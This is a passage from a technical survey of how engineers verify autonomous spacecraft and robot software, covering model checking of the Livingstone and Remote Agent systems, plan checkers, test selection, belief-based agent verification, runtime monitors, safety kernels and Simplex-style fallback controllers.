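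The rover's team introduced the planner more gradually than the Remote Agent team could. According to JPL (2025), the verification campaign began in October 2021, and most of it used simulation. The planner then controlled the real rover for about half an hour with dummy activities, later through periods of sleep and communication, and finally for a whole Martian day of real work. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) explains that these trials were meant to show whether the earlier results applied to the rover itself.

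Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the planner, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. This broad count covers anything new in the way the team worked, and only six reports involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to the rules for heating equipment, one and a half to the planner's flight software and one to a ground tool. Engineers caught far more problems on the ground than on the rover, and no problem forced them to stop using the planner. Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the planner had carried out more than 12,000 activities by December 2025.

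The models are still inaccurate, but often conservative. The ground model predicts a lower battery charge than the rover really has, so the team schedules less work than the rover could do. Some of the energy the planner saves is then wasted, because the rover has to stay awake to avoid overcharging its battery. The team has been reconciling its power models and giving the planner optional activities, such as filming dust devils, for when there is spare energy.

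## Checking the models and plans that agents reason with

Inaccurate models caused trouble on missions from Earth Observing-1 to Perseverance, but engineers could examine those models before flight because a symbolic agent keeps its model separate from the general engine that reasons with it. Pecheur's *Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems* recommends a theorem prover for the engine, a fairly small algorithm that experts could prove correct once, and a model checker for the model, which is new for every mission. Engineers can also check each finished plan against a list of rules.

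*From Livingstone to SMV* (Pecheur and Simmons) argues that people who write models for Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis system, can trust its engine as C programmers trust their compiler. That would have been optimistic for the Remote Agent's planner. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) counts 193 bugs that the team found before the flight, 57 of them in the engine. An engine may deserve that trust after several missions, but the planner's engine was still being developed.

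Pecheur also warns that a correct engine with a correct model can still make a bad system. For example, the system may fail to recognise a fault because the sensors supply too little information or the engine stops searching too soon. Model checking the combination would require describing the engine and all its data structures in the model checker's input, which would be error-prone and produce an enormous state space.

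### Sets of states as formulas

Livingstone's model of a simple valve has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. It also has a command (open, close or none) and a flow (off, low, nominal or high), which makes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations. Two of the rules are that a closed valve has no flow, and that a closed valve commanded to open will be open at the next step unless it fails. The valve can fail at any step, whatever the command.

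SPIN would store every reachable combination separately. SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University, stores a set of combinations as a formula that is true of exactly those combinations. The formula "the mode is closed and the flow is off" covers three combinations, one for each command. In a model with ten more valves, the same short formula covers about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations, because it does not restrict the other valves.

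To find the reachable states, SMV combines a formula for the initial states with a formula for the permitted steps. The result describes every state the system can reach in one step. SMV adds these states to the initial ones and repeats the process until it finds no new states. It stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one variable after another and merge branches that lead to the same outcome. The running time depends on the size of these diagrams and only indirectly on the number of states, but in the worst case the diagrams grow exponentially.

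Livingstone's models suit this method unusually well. A valve or a tank reacts to commands but follows no long procedure, and any component can fail at any time, so the state space is very wide and very shallow. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center had a model of a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. It had about 10⁵⁰ states, all within three steps of the start, and SMV could process it in less than a minute. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* reports that a later version had about 10⁵⁵ states and took a few minutes. SPIN's largest search of the executive in 1997 covered 200,000 states, but the state counts don't show which problem was harder, because most of the 10⁵⁰ states come from components that can vary more or less independently, whereas the executive's errors depended on long sequences of steps.

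The 1997 study needed six weeks of modelling by hand. Pecheur and Simmons instead wrote a translator of about 4,000 lines that converts a Livingstone model into SMV's language and converts SMV's error traces back into the model's terms. This was possible because both languages describe components that have a limited number of values and all change in step.

Many of the checks looked for gaps and contradictions in the rules. In each mode, exactly one of the conditions for moving to a next mode should hold at any step. If two hold at once, the model requires the valve to be in two modes at the same time. SMV's version of temporal logic can also express that something is possible, as in this requirement for the fuel plant:

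AG(¬broken → EF(flow = high))

AG means "in every state the system can reach", and EF means "there is some way to reach a state where". The plant satisfies the requirement if, whenever nothing has broken, some sequence of events leads to a high flow through the valve.

These checks found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which had already been tested extensively. The result is modest, but the checks took little effort once the translator existed. Using the translator still required expertise, and Pecheur reports that the engineer who used it at Kennedy faced a steep learning curve.

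Even a model without gaps or contradictions may not allow a correct diagnosis. A valve that is stuck closed looks like a healthy closed valve until somebody tries to open it. Pecheur, Cimatti and Cavada searched for such cases by running two copies of a model that receive the same commands and must give the same sensor readings. The model checker looks for a run in which one copy has a dangerous fault and the other does not. The researchers analysed large models of space vehicles this way in seconds. If the checker finds such a run, no diagnosis program can tell the two situations apart, and the designers may need another sensor. If it finds none, the readings contain enough information for a diagnosis, but Livingstone's engine might still fail to use it.

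### Running the real engine

Lindsey and Pecheur therefore tested the engine itself in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*. The user of their tool writes a script of possible commands and faults. For example, it might contain three commands in a fixed order and one of three faults at any point before, between or after them, which allows 12 runs. At each step the tool either sends a command to both Livingstone and a simulator of the machine, or injects a fault into the simulator alone. The simulator returns sensor readings, Livingstone updates its list of likely explanations, and the tool compares this list with the faults it injected. The tool saves the state before each step so that it can go back and try a different continuation, much as SPIN does.

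Lindsey and Pecheur tried the tool on a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle, with 535 components and around 10⁵⁵ states. The larger of two scripts covered only 10,216 states, and the search took more than three hours because the tool had to run a real program at every step. When it followed each run to its end before trying another, the tool visited 8,648 states to find an error of the most serious kind, compared with 154 when it tried all the short runs first.

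Deciding what to count as an error was hard. At first the tool reported an error whenever none of Livingstone's explanations exactly matched the injected faults. This produced 9,621 reports, and all but 137 were trivial cases such as a stuck valve that nobody had yet tried to move. Lindsey and Pecheur then had the tool report an error only if every explanation included a fault that had not happened. That left five reports, none trivial. But under this rule, the tool never reports an error when Livingstone detects no fault, even if a dangerous one has occurred.

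One of the five involved a valve that supplied helium to a propellant tank and stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone listed a faulty position sensor and an unknown fault as possible explanations, but not a valve stuck open. The simulator used the same model as Livingstone, so the model described the simulated machine perfectly. Specialists solved the problem by adjusting the model's estimates of how likely each fault was. Livingstone lists the most likely explanations first and can cut the list short to save time, so the true explanation had presumably ranked too low. The estimates are part of the model, so the model was arguably wrong, but a search for gaps and contradictions in its rules would not have revealed this.

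Another error was in the engine. When Livingstone returned to a saved state, it did not restore all of its internal data, and its later diagnoses were wrong. The bug was in a C++ rewrite of the engine, so even a proof of the original Lisp version would not have covered it.

Lindsey and Pecheur acknowledge that using one model for both the diagnosis and the simulation hides every difference between the model and the real machine. They consider such differences a main source of problems in developing these systems, and they were planning to connect the tool to an independent simulator.

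### Checking one plan at a time

The planner's models were harder to translate than Livingstone's, partly because they contain durations. Penix, Pecheur and Havelund translated a small sample model by hand for three model checkers. SMV took about 0.05 seconds to check it, while SPIN and a similar tool from Stanford each took about 30 seconds. But the translation covered only part of the modelling language and left out quantitative time, so the check could not have shown whether a turn would finish before a picture was due. Khatib translated planner models for UPPAAL, a model checker designed for timed systems.

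Ideally, engineers would prove that a planner's model can never lead to an undesirable plan. Smith and colleagues thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning no program could settle every case. They therefore generated many plans and checked each one.

Checking a plan is much easier than making one, because a planner must search a vast number of possible plans, while a checker only compares one finished plan with each rule. In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith loaded the Remote Agent's plans into a database and automatically translated the planner's 200-plus rules into database queries. One rule required every idle period of the ion engine to begin exactly when a period of thrust ended and to end exactly when another began. For each idle period in the plan, the query searched for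 the thrust periods on either side. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the team checked thousands of test cases.

A plan with no idle periods satisfies that rule trivially, so it gives no evidence that the planner handles idle periods correctly. Feather and Smith therefore had the checker report such plans separately. The checker also listed the thrust periods it found for each idle period, so testers could confirm that a plan had passed for the right reason.

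Checking a plan against the planner's own rules tests the planning engine but not the rules. If a rule is wrong, a plan can follow it and still harm the spacecraft. Smith and colleagues therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft experts to review an English translation. They admit that the requirements might have been incomplete and the translation wrong. Still, the experts only had to judge a short list of English sentences, which they could do without understanding the planner. A plan checker also works the same way regardless of what produced the plan, so engineers can use one on plans written by a language model.

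### Choosing which situations to test

A plan checker cannot help with situations on which the planner has not been run. The Remote Agent's testers described each situation by 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the camera's health and the duration of turns, and chose a few values for each. One set of 126 tests was meant to include every pair of values for any two parameters. Another set of 119 tests changed one parameter at a time from a situation known to work, so that the cause of any failure would be obvious.

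Additional tests brought the total to 289. Starting the tests and the automatic checks took about half a day of work in each round. Updating the tests and tools took three weeks, mainly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and reviewing the results took another week and a half. Faster computers would therefore not have allowed many more tests.

The two main test sets found 88% of the known bugs that made the planner produce a wrong plan or run out of time, but only half of the known bugs in the engine and the interfaces. They also missed a bug that depended on three continuous quantities: how long the ion engine took to start, how long remained until the next session of asteroid pictures, and how long the spacecraft took to turn from its thrusting position to the first asteroid. The team found this bug by chance while integrating the software. Testing every pair of values cannot guarantee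 catching such a bug. Testing every triple might have missed it too, because the testers had chosen the values largely by intuition. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three quantities would have identified the values worth testing.

The engineers of Earth Observing-1 had even more combinations to test. They used 22 parameters for the satellite's state and 16 for the observations it was to make. Even with only two values for each parameter, one normal and one faulty, there are 2³⁸ combinations, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹. Each test took two hours, so running them all on a single testbed would have taken more than 60 million years. JPL was able to run about 2,400 tests.

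JPL chose five values for each of the 38 parameters and decided to test every combination of values for each pair of parameters. There are 703 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 17,575 combinations in all, which is far too many to test separately. But each test sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 combinations at once, and JPL planned to use fewer than 100 tests. A planner could still work for all five values of a parameter and fail for a sixth. JPL partly addressed this with further tests that drew values at random from around the normal ones.

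### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Some symbolic agents have a program that describes their choices directly. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster study programs made up of beliefs, goals and rules for acting on them. In one example, an agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food, so it adopts the goal of going to the shop. An agent's intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms are metaphors, and a belief, for example, is just an entry in a list.

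Because the list is explicit, a formula can refer to it. For a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake, Fisher and colleagues verified this requirement, in which B means "the robot believes that":

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The robot never believes it can leave an area unless it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The model checker, a descendant of Java PathFinder, runs the agent's own program and tries every combination of incoming information. This is feasible because other software reduces the raw sensor readings to a few yes-or-no signals, such as "survivor detected", before they reach the agent.

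A robot can satisfy this requirement and still abandon a survivor its sensors missed under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues accept this, arguing that nobody can model the real world exactly and that people count as behaving safely if they make the best choice they can with the information they have. They also want to distinguish a robot that causes danger knowingly from one that causes it by accident. The comparison with people is limited, because aviation authorities test pilots' eyesight as well as their judgement. But Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of the robot's beliefs as a separate problem for other methods. If those methods establish that the sensors detect every survivor, engineers can combine the two results and conclude that the robot will either find the person or leave an area that is really empty.

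Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, applied the method to an agent that flew a simulated unmanned aircraft. They checked 23 properties, most of which they derived from Britain's Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about good airmanship. Three of the rules concern collisions, and all three became the same formula:

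□(B intruder → ◇B emergency_avoid)

Under Webster and colleagues' formula, if the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency procedure. The formula sets no deadline and does not include the distance between the aircraft. To conclude that the aircraft will avoid a collision, Webster and colleagues have to assume that the sensor detects every intruder, that the route planner finds a way around it and that the flight controls follow the route.

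Within those limits, the method found a real bug. The agent was supposed to delete each belief about its fuel level after using it, but the model checker found a run in which one such belief remained. The agent could then have held two conflicting beliefs about its fuel level and approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulations had missed the bug because the simulated aircraft always started with plenty of fuel. Adding one deletion fixed the bug. The model checker then took almost two hours to confirm the property, although it explored only 365 states.

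One rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. To check it, Webster and colleagues had to add positions, speeds and headings to their model of the surroundings. They model checked a head-on encounter for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the rule always held. With the longest range, the smallest distance between the aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in a more realistic flight simulator. The difference arose partly because aircraft in the model turned instantly, and adding a realistic turning rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet. All three distances satisfy the 500-foot limit. With a 900-foot limit, both versions of the model would have passed in this encounter, even though the aircraft in the flight simulator broke the rule.

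Webster and colleagues point out that a more detailed model can also make the check less general. When the agent receives only a yes-or-no warning, the model checker can try both possibilities at every step, but once the model contains actual flight paths, the checker tries only the warnings those paths produce.

Neither group applied these methods to learned systems. Pecheur listed neural networks among the topics for further study and said they would require new mathematics. Fisher and colleagues placed neural networks in the control software beneath the agent, where engineers would rely on mathematical analysis and simulated tests. If a neural network replaced the aircraft's collision sensor, the proof about the agent's choices would still hold because it covers both possible warnings, but engineers would need evidence that the network gives the right one. If a network replaced the agent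 as well, the formulas would have no list of beliefs to refer to.

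## Monitors that compare a running agent with its specification

Runtime verification checks one actual run of a program against a specification, either during the run or afterwards from a log. It needs no list of an agent's beliefs and no model of how the agent makes its choices. As Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, it therefore works even on a black box, a system for which nobody has a model. This makes it a natural candidate for learned systems, provided somebody can say what the events in the log mean.

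### From events to a verdict

Engineers instrument the program by adding instructions that report selected events as they occur. Java PathExplorer, a tool from NASA Ames, adds these instructions automatically to compiled Java programs. It follows a single run, while Java PathFinder also searches for others. The user picks the variables that matter and names conditions on them, such as "camera on" for a certain value of a switch variable (Havelund and Rosu, 2002, *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer*). The specification uses only these names, so engineers can write it before the program exists. The instrumented program sends the events to a monitor, a separate program that compares them with the specification and can run on another computer.

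One of the rules that SPIN checked in 1997 makes a good example. It required the executive to inform every task that relied on a broken property, but it set no deadline. This version allows five steps, where each reported event counts as one step:

□(broken → ◇≤5 informed)

Several tasks may rely on the same property, so the monitor keeps a copy of the rule for each task. Havelund and Goldberg give a similar rule that a program must open a file before closing it.

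*Experiments with Test Case Generation and Runtime Analysis* (Artho, Drusinsky and colleagues) describes a monitor that rewrites its formula after every event. If the formula is "eventually F" and F holds at the current event, the formula is satisfied. Otherwise, the monitor keeps "eventually F" and checks it against the rest of the run. If the formula has a deadline, the monitor also reduces the number of steps left by one. In the run below, tasks A and B both need the camera.

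| Step | Event | Steps left to inform A | Steps left to inform B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task A locks "camera on" | – | – | undecided |
| 2 | Task B locks "camera on" | – | – | undecided |
| 3 | The camera loses power | 5 | 5 | undecided |
| 4 | The executive informs task A | done | 4 | undecided |
| 5 | A heater turns on | – | 3 | undecided |
| 6 | Task C starts | – | 2 | undecided |
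| 7 | The heater turns off | – | 1 | undecided |
| 8 | Task C ends | – | 0 | false |

At step 8 the deadline passes and the executive has not informed task B, so the verdict is "false", and no later event can change it. If the executive had informed task B at step 8, the verdict would have stayed "undecided", because the camera could always fail again.

Bauer and colleagues give a general way to build such monitors. They construct one automaton for the runs that satisfy a formula and another for the runs that violate it, and the monitor steps both along with the program. The verdict is "false" once no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula, "true" once no continuation could violate it, and "undecided" until then. One of their example rules says that a program must not start any new threads until it has finished initialising. If the program finishes initialising without starting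 any, the verdict becomes "true", because nothing that happens later can break the rule. In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In practice, almost all the monitors they built for a collection of common specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

The original rule, without the deadline, never gets a verdict, because the executive might still inform task B later. Java PathExplorer reaches a verdict by treating the last event of a run as if it repeated forever. If the test ends while task B is still waiting, the tool reports a violation, even if the executive was about to inform task B. Bauer and colleagues consider verdicts of only "true" or "false" misleading for this reason. A deadline avoids the problem, but somebody has to justify its length. Counting events is also a poor way to measure time, because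 if engineers later have the program report more kinds of event, the same five steps go by sooner. Some monitors can measure real time instead.

### What a single run can show

A monitor examines the real program, so nobody has to translate the program by hand, as the Ames group did in 1997. It also avoids state explosion, because it follows only one run and usually has to store very little of it. Artho and colleagues checked 100 million events against a rule for traffic lights in less than three minutes.

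However, a monitor's verdict covers only the run it observes. A deadlock monitor would have reported nothing in any of the Remote Agent's runs on the ground.

Some tools check one run for signs of errors that could occur in others. Havelund's *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs* describes two such methods, one for deadlocks and one for data races, in which two tasks use the same variable at once and at least one of them changes it. The deadlock method records the order in which each task takes its locks. If one task takes lock 1 and then lock 2, while another takes lock 2 and then lock 1, the two could block each other, even if they did not in this run. Havelund and Rosu report that this kind of analysis found a deadlock in a 35,000-line rover controller with very little effort. This analysis would not have predicted the 1999 deadlock, though, because that deadlock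 involved signals and Java PathExplorer checked only for cycles of locks.

### The K9 rover experiment

In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe how researchers at Ames compared runtime verification with three other methods on K9, an experimental Mars rover. Four teams of two people looked for bugs in the rover's executive, which carries out plans much as the Remote Agent's did. One team used Java PathFinder for model checking. Another did runtime verification with Java PathExplorer and DBRover, a commercial monitor for temporal logic. A third used PolySpace, a static analyser, which examines a program's code without running it, and the fourth tested the program in the conventional way.

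The researchers put back 12 bugs that the executive's developers had fixed. They used one as a training example, and another turned out to be unreachable, which left ten. The teams had three days of training, then 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the code, and reported on their work every hour.

All three teams that worked on the Java version found the simplest deadlock. The model-checking and runtime-analysis teams also found a subtler one, which the testers missed. Only the model-checking team found the most complex deadlock, which, like the Remote Agent's, involved waiting for signals. The runtime-analysis team found the one reachable data race in every version. The model-checking team looked for races late and found it only in the last version, and the testers never found it. The runtime-analysis team also found the most errors in how the executive carried out plans. The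 testers had tried malformed plans, but not systematically, and missed both bugs that such plans would have triggered.

The static analysis team worked on a separate C version with different bugs, so its results are not comparable. Its longer runs generally took about eight hours, and PolySpace flagged so many possible errors that the team overlooked some obvious real ones.

Brat and colleagues conclude that the advanced tools did very well on concurrency errors, where testing is often weakest. The evidence for this is reasonable because the results fit what each tool can and cannot detect. An overall ranking would have much weaker support. The teams also reported 18 bugs that nobody had planted, 15 of them in carrying out plans, and model checking found only two of these. Brat and colleagues left all 18 out of the comparison because they could not tell which reports described the same bug.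 This is understandable, but it means the comparison rests on ten bugs that developers had already found. One member of the runtime team was also unusually good at finding errors by reading code, and with two people in a team, the effect of the tool cannot be separated from the skill of its user. Several of the experimenters had also built the tools themselves.

The temporal logic monitor was used less than the researchers had hoped. The team had to write formulas and insert code to report the right events for every test plan, and with small plans it was quicker to read the printed output. Artho and colleagues, writing about the same experiment, credit the monitor with finding most of the plan-execution errors. Brat and colleagues, who draw on the hourly reports and interviews with the teams, say that the runtime team found many of these errors by comparing printed output with the expected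 result. Their account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

The researchers responded by generating the formulas automatically. A K9 plan lists tasks with their time windows and what should happen if a task fails. If the plan requires a drive to begin between one and five time units after the plan starts, a program can turn that line directly into a formula. Artho and colleagues also used a model checker to generate the plans, covering every structure up to a given size. This combination gets around the main weakness of a monitor, which is that somebody has to supply the runs. The approach depends on a plan language in which every line has one agreed meaning.

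### Spacecraft, aircraft and robots

Artho and colleagues also monitored a fault protection system, the part of a spacecraft's software that responds to failures. They found a bug that had been present in a version flown in space. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Havelund and others later applied the idea to logs from tests of the Curiosity rover's flight software. They did not need to add instrumentation, because spacecraft software has to report its actions to the ground anyway.

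In *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger looked for monitors that could work during a mission. They were developing software to run Gateway, a planned NASA space station near the Moon, for long periods without a crew. Their shortlist included Copilot, from NASA's Langley Research Center, and R2U2, from Ames and Iowa State University. Copilot had already worked in operation on unmanned aircraft, although they do not say what faults it caught. R2U2 can project the current trend forward and check the predicted states as well as the present one. The researchers found no operational tool that went further and model checked the possible futures.

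They also had to decide where the monitor should get its data. A monitor built into the flight software can read any variable, but it may disturb the program it monitors. A monitor on a separate computer can read the spacecraft's data bus without interfering, but it receives only what other computers send over the bus.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) write a contract for each important node, stating the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. Their software turns the contracts into monitors, which they tried on a rover that inspects a nuclear storage site. ROSMonitoring, a tool that some of the same researchers helped build, places monitors between the nodes, where they can log or block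 messages. Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to rely mostly on testing for nodes that use machine learning. A monitor can still check the messages these nodes send.

### When the event is itself a guess

Havelund and Rosu deliberately leave open what it means for a named condition to hold. It could mean that one variable is larger than another, or that a task has acquired a lock. Engineers have to connect each condition to the program, which can be harder than it sounds. In the fault protection system, several points in the code could have counted as the moment when "a response completes", and they differed subtly. Artho and colleagues had the most success when they tied such terms closely to the program's inputs and outputs.

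A monitor also needs correct data. When Deep Space 1 lost a reading about its engine, a monitor that used the same data would have been misled along with the Remote Agent. The rule that a monitor checks can be wrong too. During a SpaceX launch in November 2020, a check reported that three temperature sensors on the propellant heaters were out of range. Dabney and colleagues explain that the heaters were working correctly and the limit was too conservative.

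Even a correct verdict may come too late. In the camera example, the monitor reports the violation five steps after the power failed, by which time task B may have tried to take its picture. A monitor that checks whether aircraft stay 500 feet apart reports a violation only when they are already too close. Engineers can add a margin to the limit or predict a few seconds ahead, but they still need something that can act on the warning, such as a safety kernel that blocks dangerous commands.

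Suppose a rover has to stop within five steps of detecting an obstacle:

□(obstacle_ahead → ◇≤5 stopped)

If the event "obstacle ahead" comes from a laser rangefinder, it might mean that something is less than two metres away. Engineers can write that definition down and measure how often the sensor gets it wrong. When a neural network detects the event from camera images, the network's weights determine what counts as an obstacle. That may include some shadows and exclude some pale rocks, and retraining the network can change the event's meaning even if the rule stays the same.

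The monitor then fails in the case that matters most, when the network misses a rock. The event "obstacle ahead" never occurs, so the rule does not require the rover to stop, and the monitor reports no violation while the rover drives into the rock. The steering software uses the same network output, so it makes the same mistake at the same time. Webster and colleagues' collision rule for aircraft had the same gap, although their sensor was at least a separate component with a specified function.

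A second sensor helps if it works differently. Engineers could require that whenever the rangefinder measures something within two metres, the network reports an obstacle within the next few images. The monitor would then catch the missed rock, but not a hole in the ground that the rangefinder's beam passes over. Rules about the wheels, the battery or the commands sent to the motors still work, because those events do not come from the network.

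## Safety kernels and trusted fallback controllers

A safety kernel is a small trusted program that every command to the machine must pass through, and it refuses commands that would break a safety rule. Engineers can then verify only the kernel and leave the agent unverified. *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, by Wika and Knight, presents this as a main benefit of the design.

Proving something about a short program is a much smaller job than testing the whole agent, which is not realistic if failures have to be extremely rare. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) estimates that testers would need about a billion hours without a failure, or some 114,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

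### What a kernel can and cannot prevent

The idea comes from computer security, where a kernel checks every attempt by a program to read or change data. Rushby lists three requirements: the kernel must enforce the rules correctly, which means it has to be small enough to analyse completely; programs must be unable to bypass it; and it must protect itself from modification. Ammann (1994) points out in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* that designers of security kernels assume an enemy wrote all the other software. A proof that holds under that assumption also holds when the other software is an agent whose reasoning nobody can follow.

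Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same approach could prevent accidents. He concluded that it could rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. It does little about faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, because a kernel influences other programs mainly by limiting what they can do. If programs can fire a weapon only through the kernel, and the kernel does not let them fire before aiming, then no program can do so. But the kernel cannot make a program aim well, or fire at all.

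Ammann built an example for traffic lights, whose controllers can exceed 10 megabytes of source code. His kernel offers seven operations, such as turning the light for one direction green, and the rest of the software cannot change the lights in any other way. Before turning a light green, the kernel checks that all conflicting directions have been red long enough for cars to clear the junction. Before turning a light red, it checks that the light has been yellow for the time set by the traffic engineer, which is at least three seconds. Ammann states the general requirement as:

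∀α ∈ op\*, P(α)

Here op\* contains every sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel, and P is the safety rule. The rule has to hold after every sequence, including those that no sensible controller would produce. This is possible only if the kernel controls everything the rule mentions. The proof then only has to show that the rule holds at the start and that each of the seven operations preserves it. Working through the proofs also exposed a gap in the specification, which had not ruled out a direction that conflicts with itself and whose light could therefore never turn green.

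Ammann deliberately left out the rule that a green light must stay green for a minimum time. Breaking that rule causes no collision, and the controller has to break it to let an ambulance through. The kernel also doesn't require any light ever to turn green. The proof would still hold for a junction where every light stays red forever, even though Ammann counts interruptions of service as a safety concern.

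The kernel tracks which lights it has commanded, but it can't detect which lamps are lit, so a short circuit could still show green in two conflicting directions. Traffic lights already have a separate hardware unit that detects this and switches the junction to flashing lights. However, that unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds between the start of yellow and the next green at every junction. If a junction needs six seconds, the hardware unit would allow five, but the kernel, which uses that junction's own settings, would not.

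### Railways, robots and spacecraft

In 1989, Austria's railways began using a similar gate in ELEKTRA, an interlocking system that prevents signallers from giving two trains conflicting routes. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports about 15 installations by 1995. ELEKTRA has two channels with different designs. One works out the commands for the signals and points, and the other, called the safety bag, checks them against rules about what would be dangerous. A command takes effect only if both channels agree. An early prototype had 100 to 200 such rules, written in a language for expert systems. Symbolic AI therefore did the checking in ELEKTRA, whereas on Deep Space 1 it was the program that needed to be checked. Railways suit this method because a refused command usually leaves a signal at red and a train standing still.

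Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels together unless the channels fail independently, and Rushby cites several experiments in which separately written versions of a program did not. The safety bag has some advantage here because its rules describe dangers and do not repeat the other channel's calculation. Still, both channels could rely on the same mistaken assumption about the track layout.

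At LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, researchers put a checker called R2C between their robots' decision-making software and the modules that ran the motors and sensors. According to Ingrand's *LAAS architecture*, R2C monitored every request to the modules and every reply to keep an up-to-date record of the modules' state. It rejected requests that conflicted with a formal model of allowed and forbidden states. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) describes how software built the checker automatically from such a model. The resulting checker resembled the decision diagrams used by the model checker SMV, so each check took a bounded time, and engineers could verify the checker's temporal properties in advance. On real robots, it caught design errors in the decision-making software that Py and Ingrand believe would have had disastrous consequences.

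R2C controlled which services the modules started and how those services interacted, but not what happened inside a module. If it approved a request to drive to the door, for example, it could not control the code that turned the wheels. Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues replaced it in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots* with a controller that also covered the modules' internal steps. To do this, they had to model the modules in much more detail.

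The Remote Agent had a simpler safeguard. A task in Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software carried all messages between the agent and the spacecraft. On a single command from the ground or the onboard fault protection, this task would cut off the agent's communication and then stop the program. Nayak and colleagues say this was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

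With this switch in place, the team saw only two ways the agent could endanger the spacecraft: it could use too much memory, bandwidth or processor time, or it could issue improper commands. The team tested the first danger by making the agent run a script that deliberately consumed those resources. For the second, engineers reviewed the commands from the planned scenarios before the flight and ran automatic checks of the flight rules. The switch did not check individual commands, so the spacecraft could have executed a bad one before anyone used the switch. Even a gate that screened each command would not have prevented the 1999 deadlock, because the agent never sent the command to shut down the engine.

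Earth Observing-1 had three layers of checks. The planner scheduled only activities that its model allowed. Before each command, the executive checked that the spacecraft was in the right state. It then checked that the command had arrived and, later, that it had produced the expected effect. Below the executive, the satellite's original flight software had independent fault protection. The agent ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main computer. In testing, JPL used the executive's rules to check the planner and a simulator to check the executive.

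Some commands did not get the triple redundancy that JPL claims for these checks. Readings reached the executive at varying rates, so it could not always complete its checks, and the engineers omitted several of them for time-critical commands. JPL acknowledges that the executive then lost its ability to issue "safe" commands and sent them much as the original command sequences would have. The layers could also share mistakes, because the engineers built the planner's and the executive's models from the same operations documents. A check with a wrong rule can also block a good command, as when one of the executive's own checks, the transceiver rule, stopped a scheduled downlink in July 2004.

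### A controller to fall back on

Refusing a command is enough only if the machine is safe when it receives no command. A moving car is not safe without commands, so its gate must also be able to act. *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles* (Brini, Crubille and colleagues, 2018) proposes a safety bag that can take actions as well as disable them.

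In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general design of this kind, called Simplex, to let engineers upgrade control software while a machine was running, without having to trust the new version. As Sha explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), an untrusted controller of any complexity normally runs the machine, while a simpler controller stands by that performs less well but that engineers have verified. Sha compares this with the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

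A switching rule decides which controller's commands reach the machine. It relies on the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s has not crashed, but its state is no longer recoverable. At each step, the switching rule computes every state the machine could reach by the next step under the untrusted controller's command. If all of those states are recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

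The machine stays safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state. Any command that passes the gate leads to another recoverable state, and once the simple controller takes over, it keeps the machine in recoverable states. This argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so it also applies to a neural network. Engineers have put limiters of this kind around learned controllers.

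The difficulty lies in finding the recoverable set. For a machine that behaves almost linearly, such as a pendulum balanced close to upright, engineers can describe a suitable set with one inequality:

xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x lists the deviations from the target, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and P is a table of numbers that engineers calculate beforehand. Checking the inequality takes only a few multiplications. When the set is very hard to calculate, as it can be for more complicated machines, engineers can use a smaller set they are sure about, but the simple controller will then take over when it does not need to.

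### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle's fallback is to brake in a straight line before it reaches a stationary obstacle. If the vehicle is travelling at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay t, and they then slow it at a constant rate a, it stops after a distance of:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

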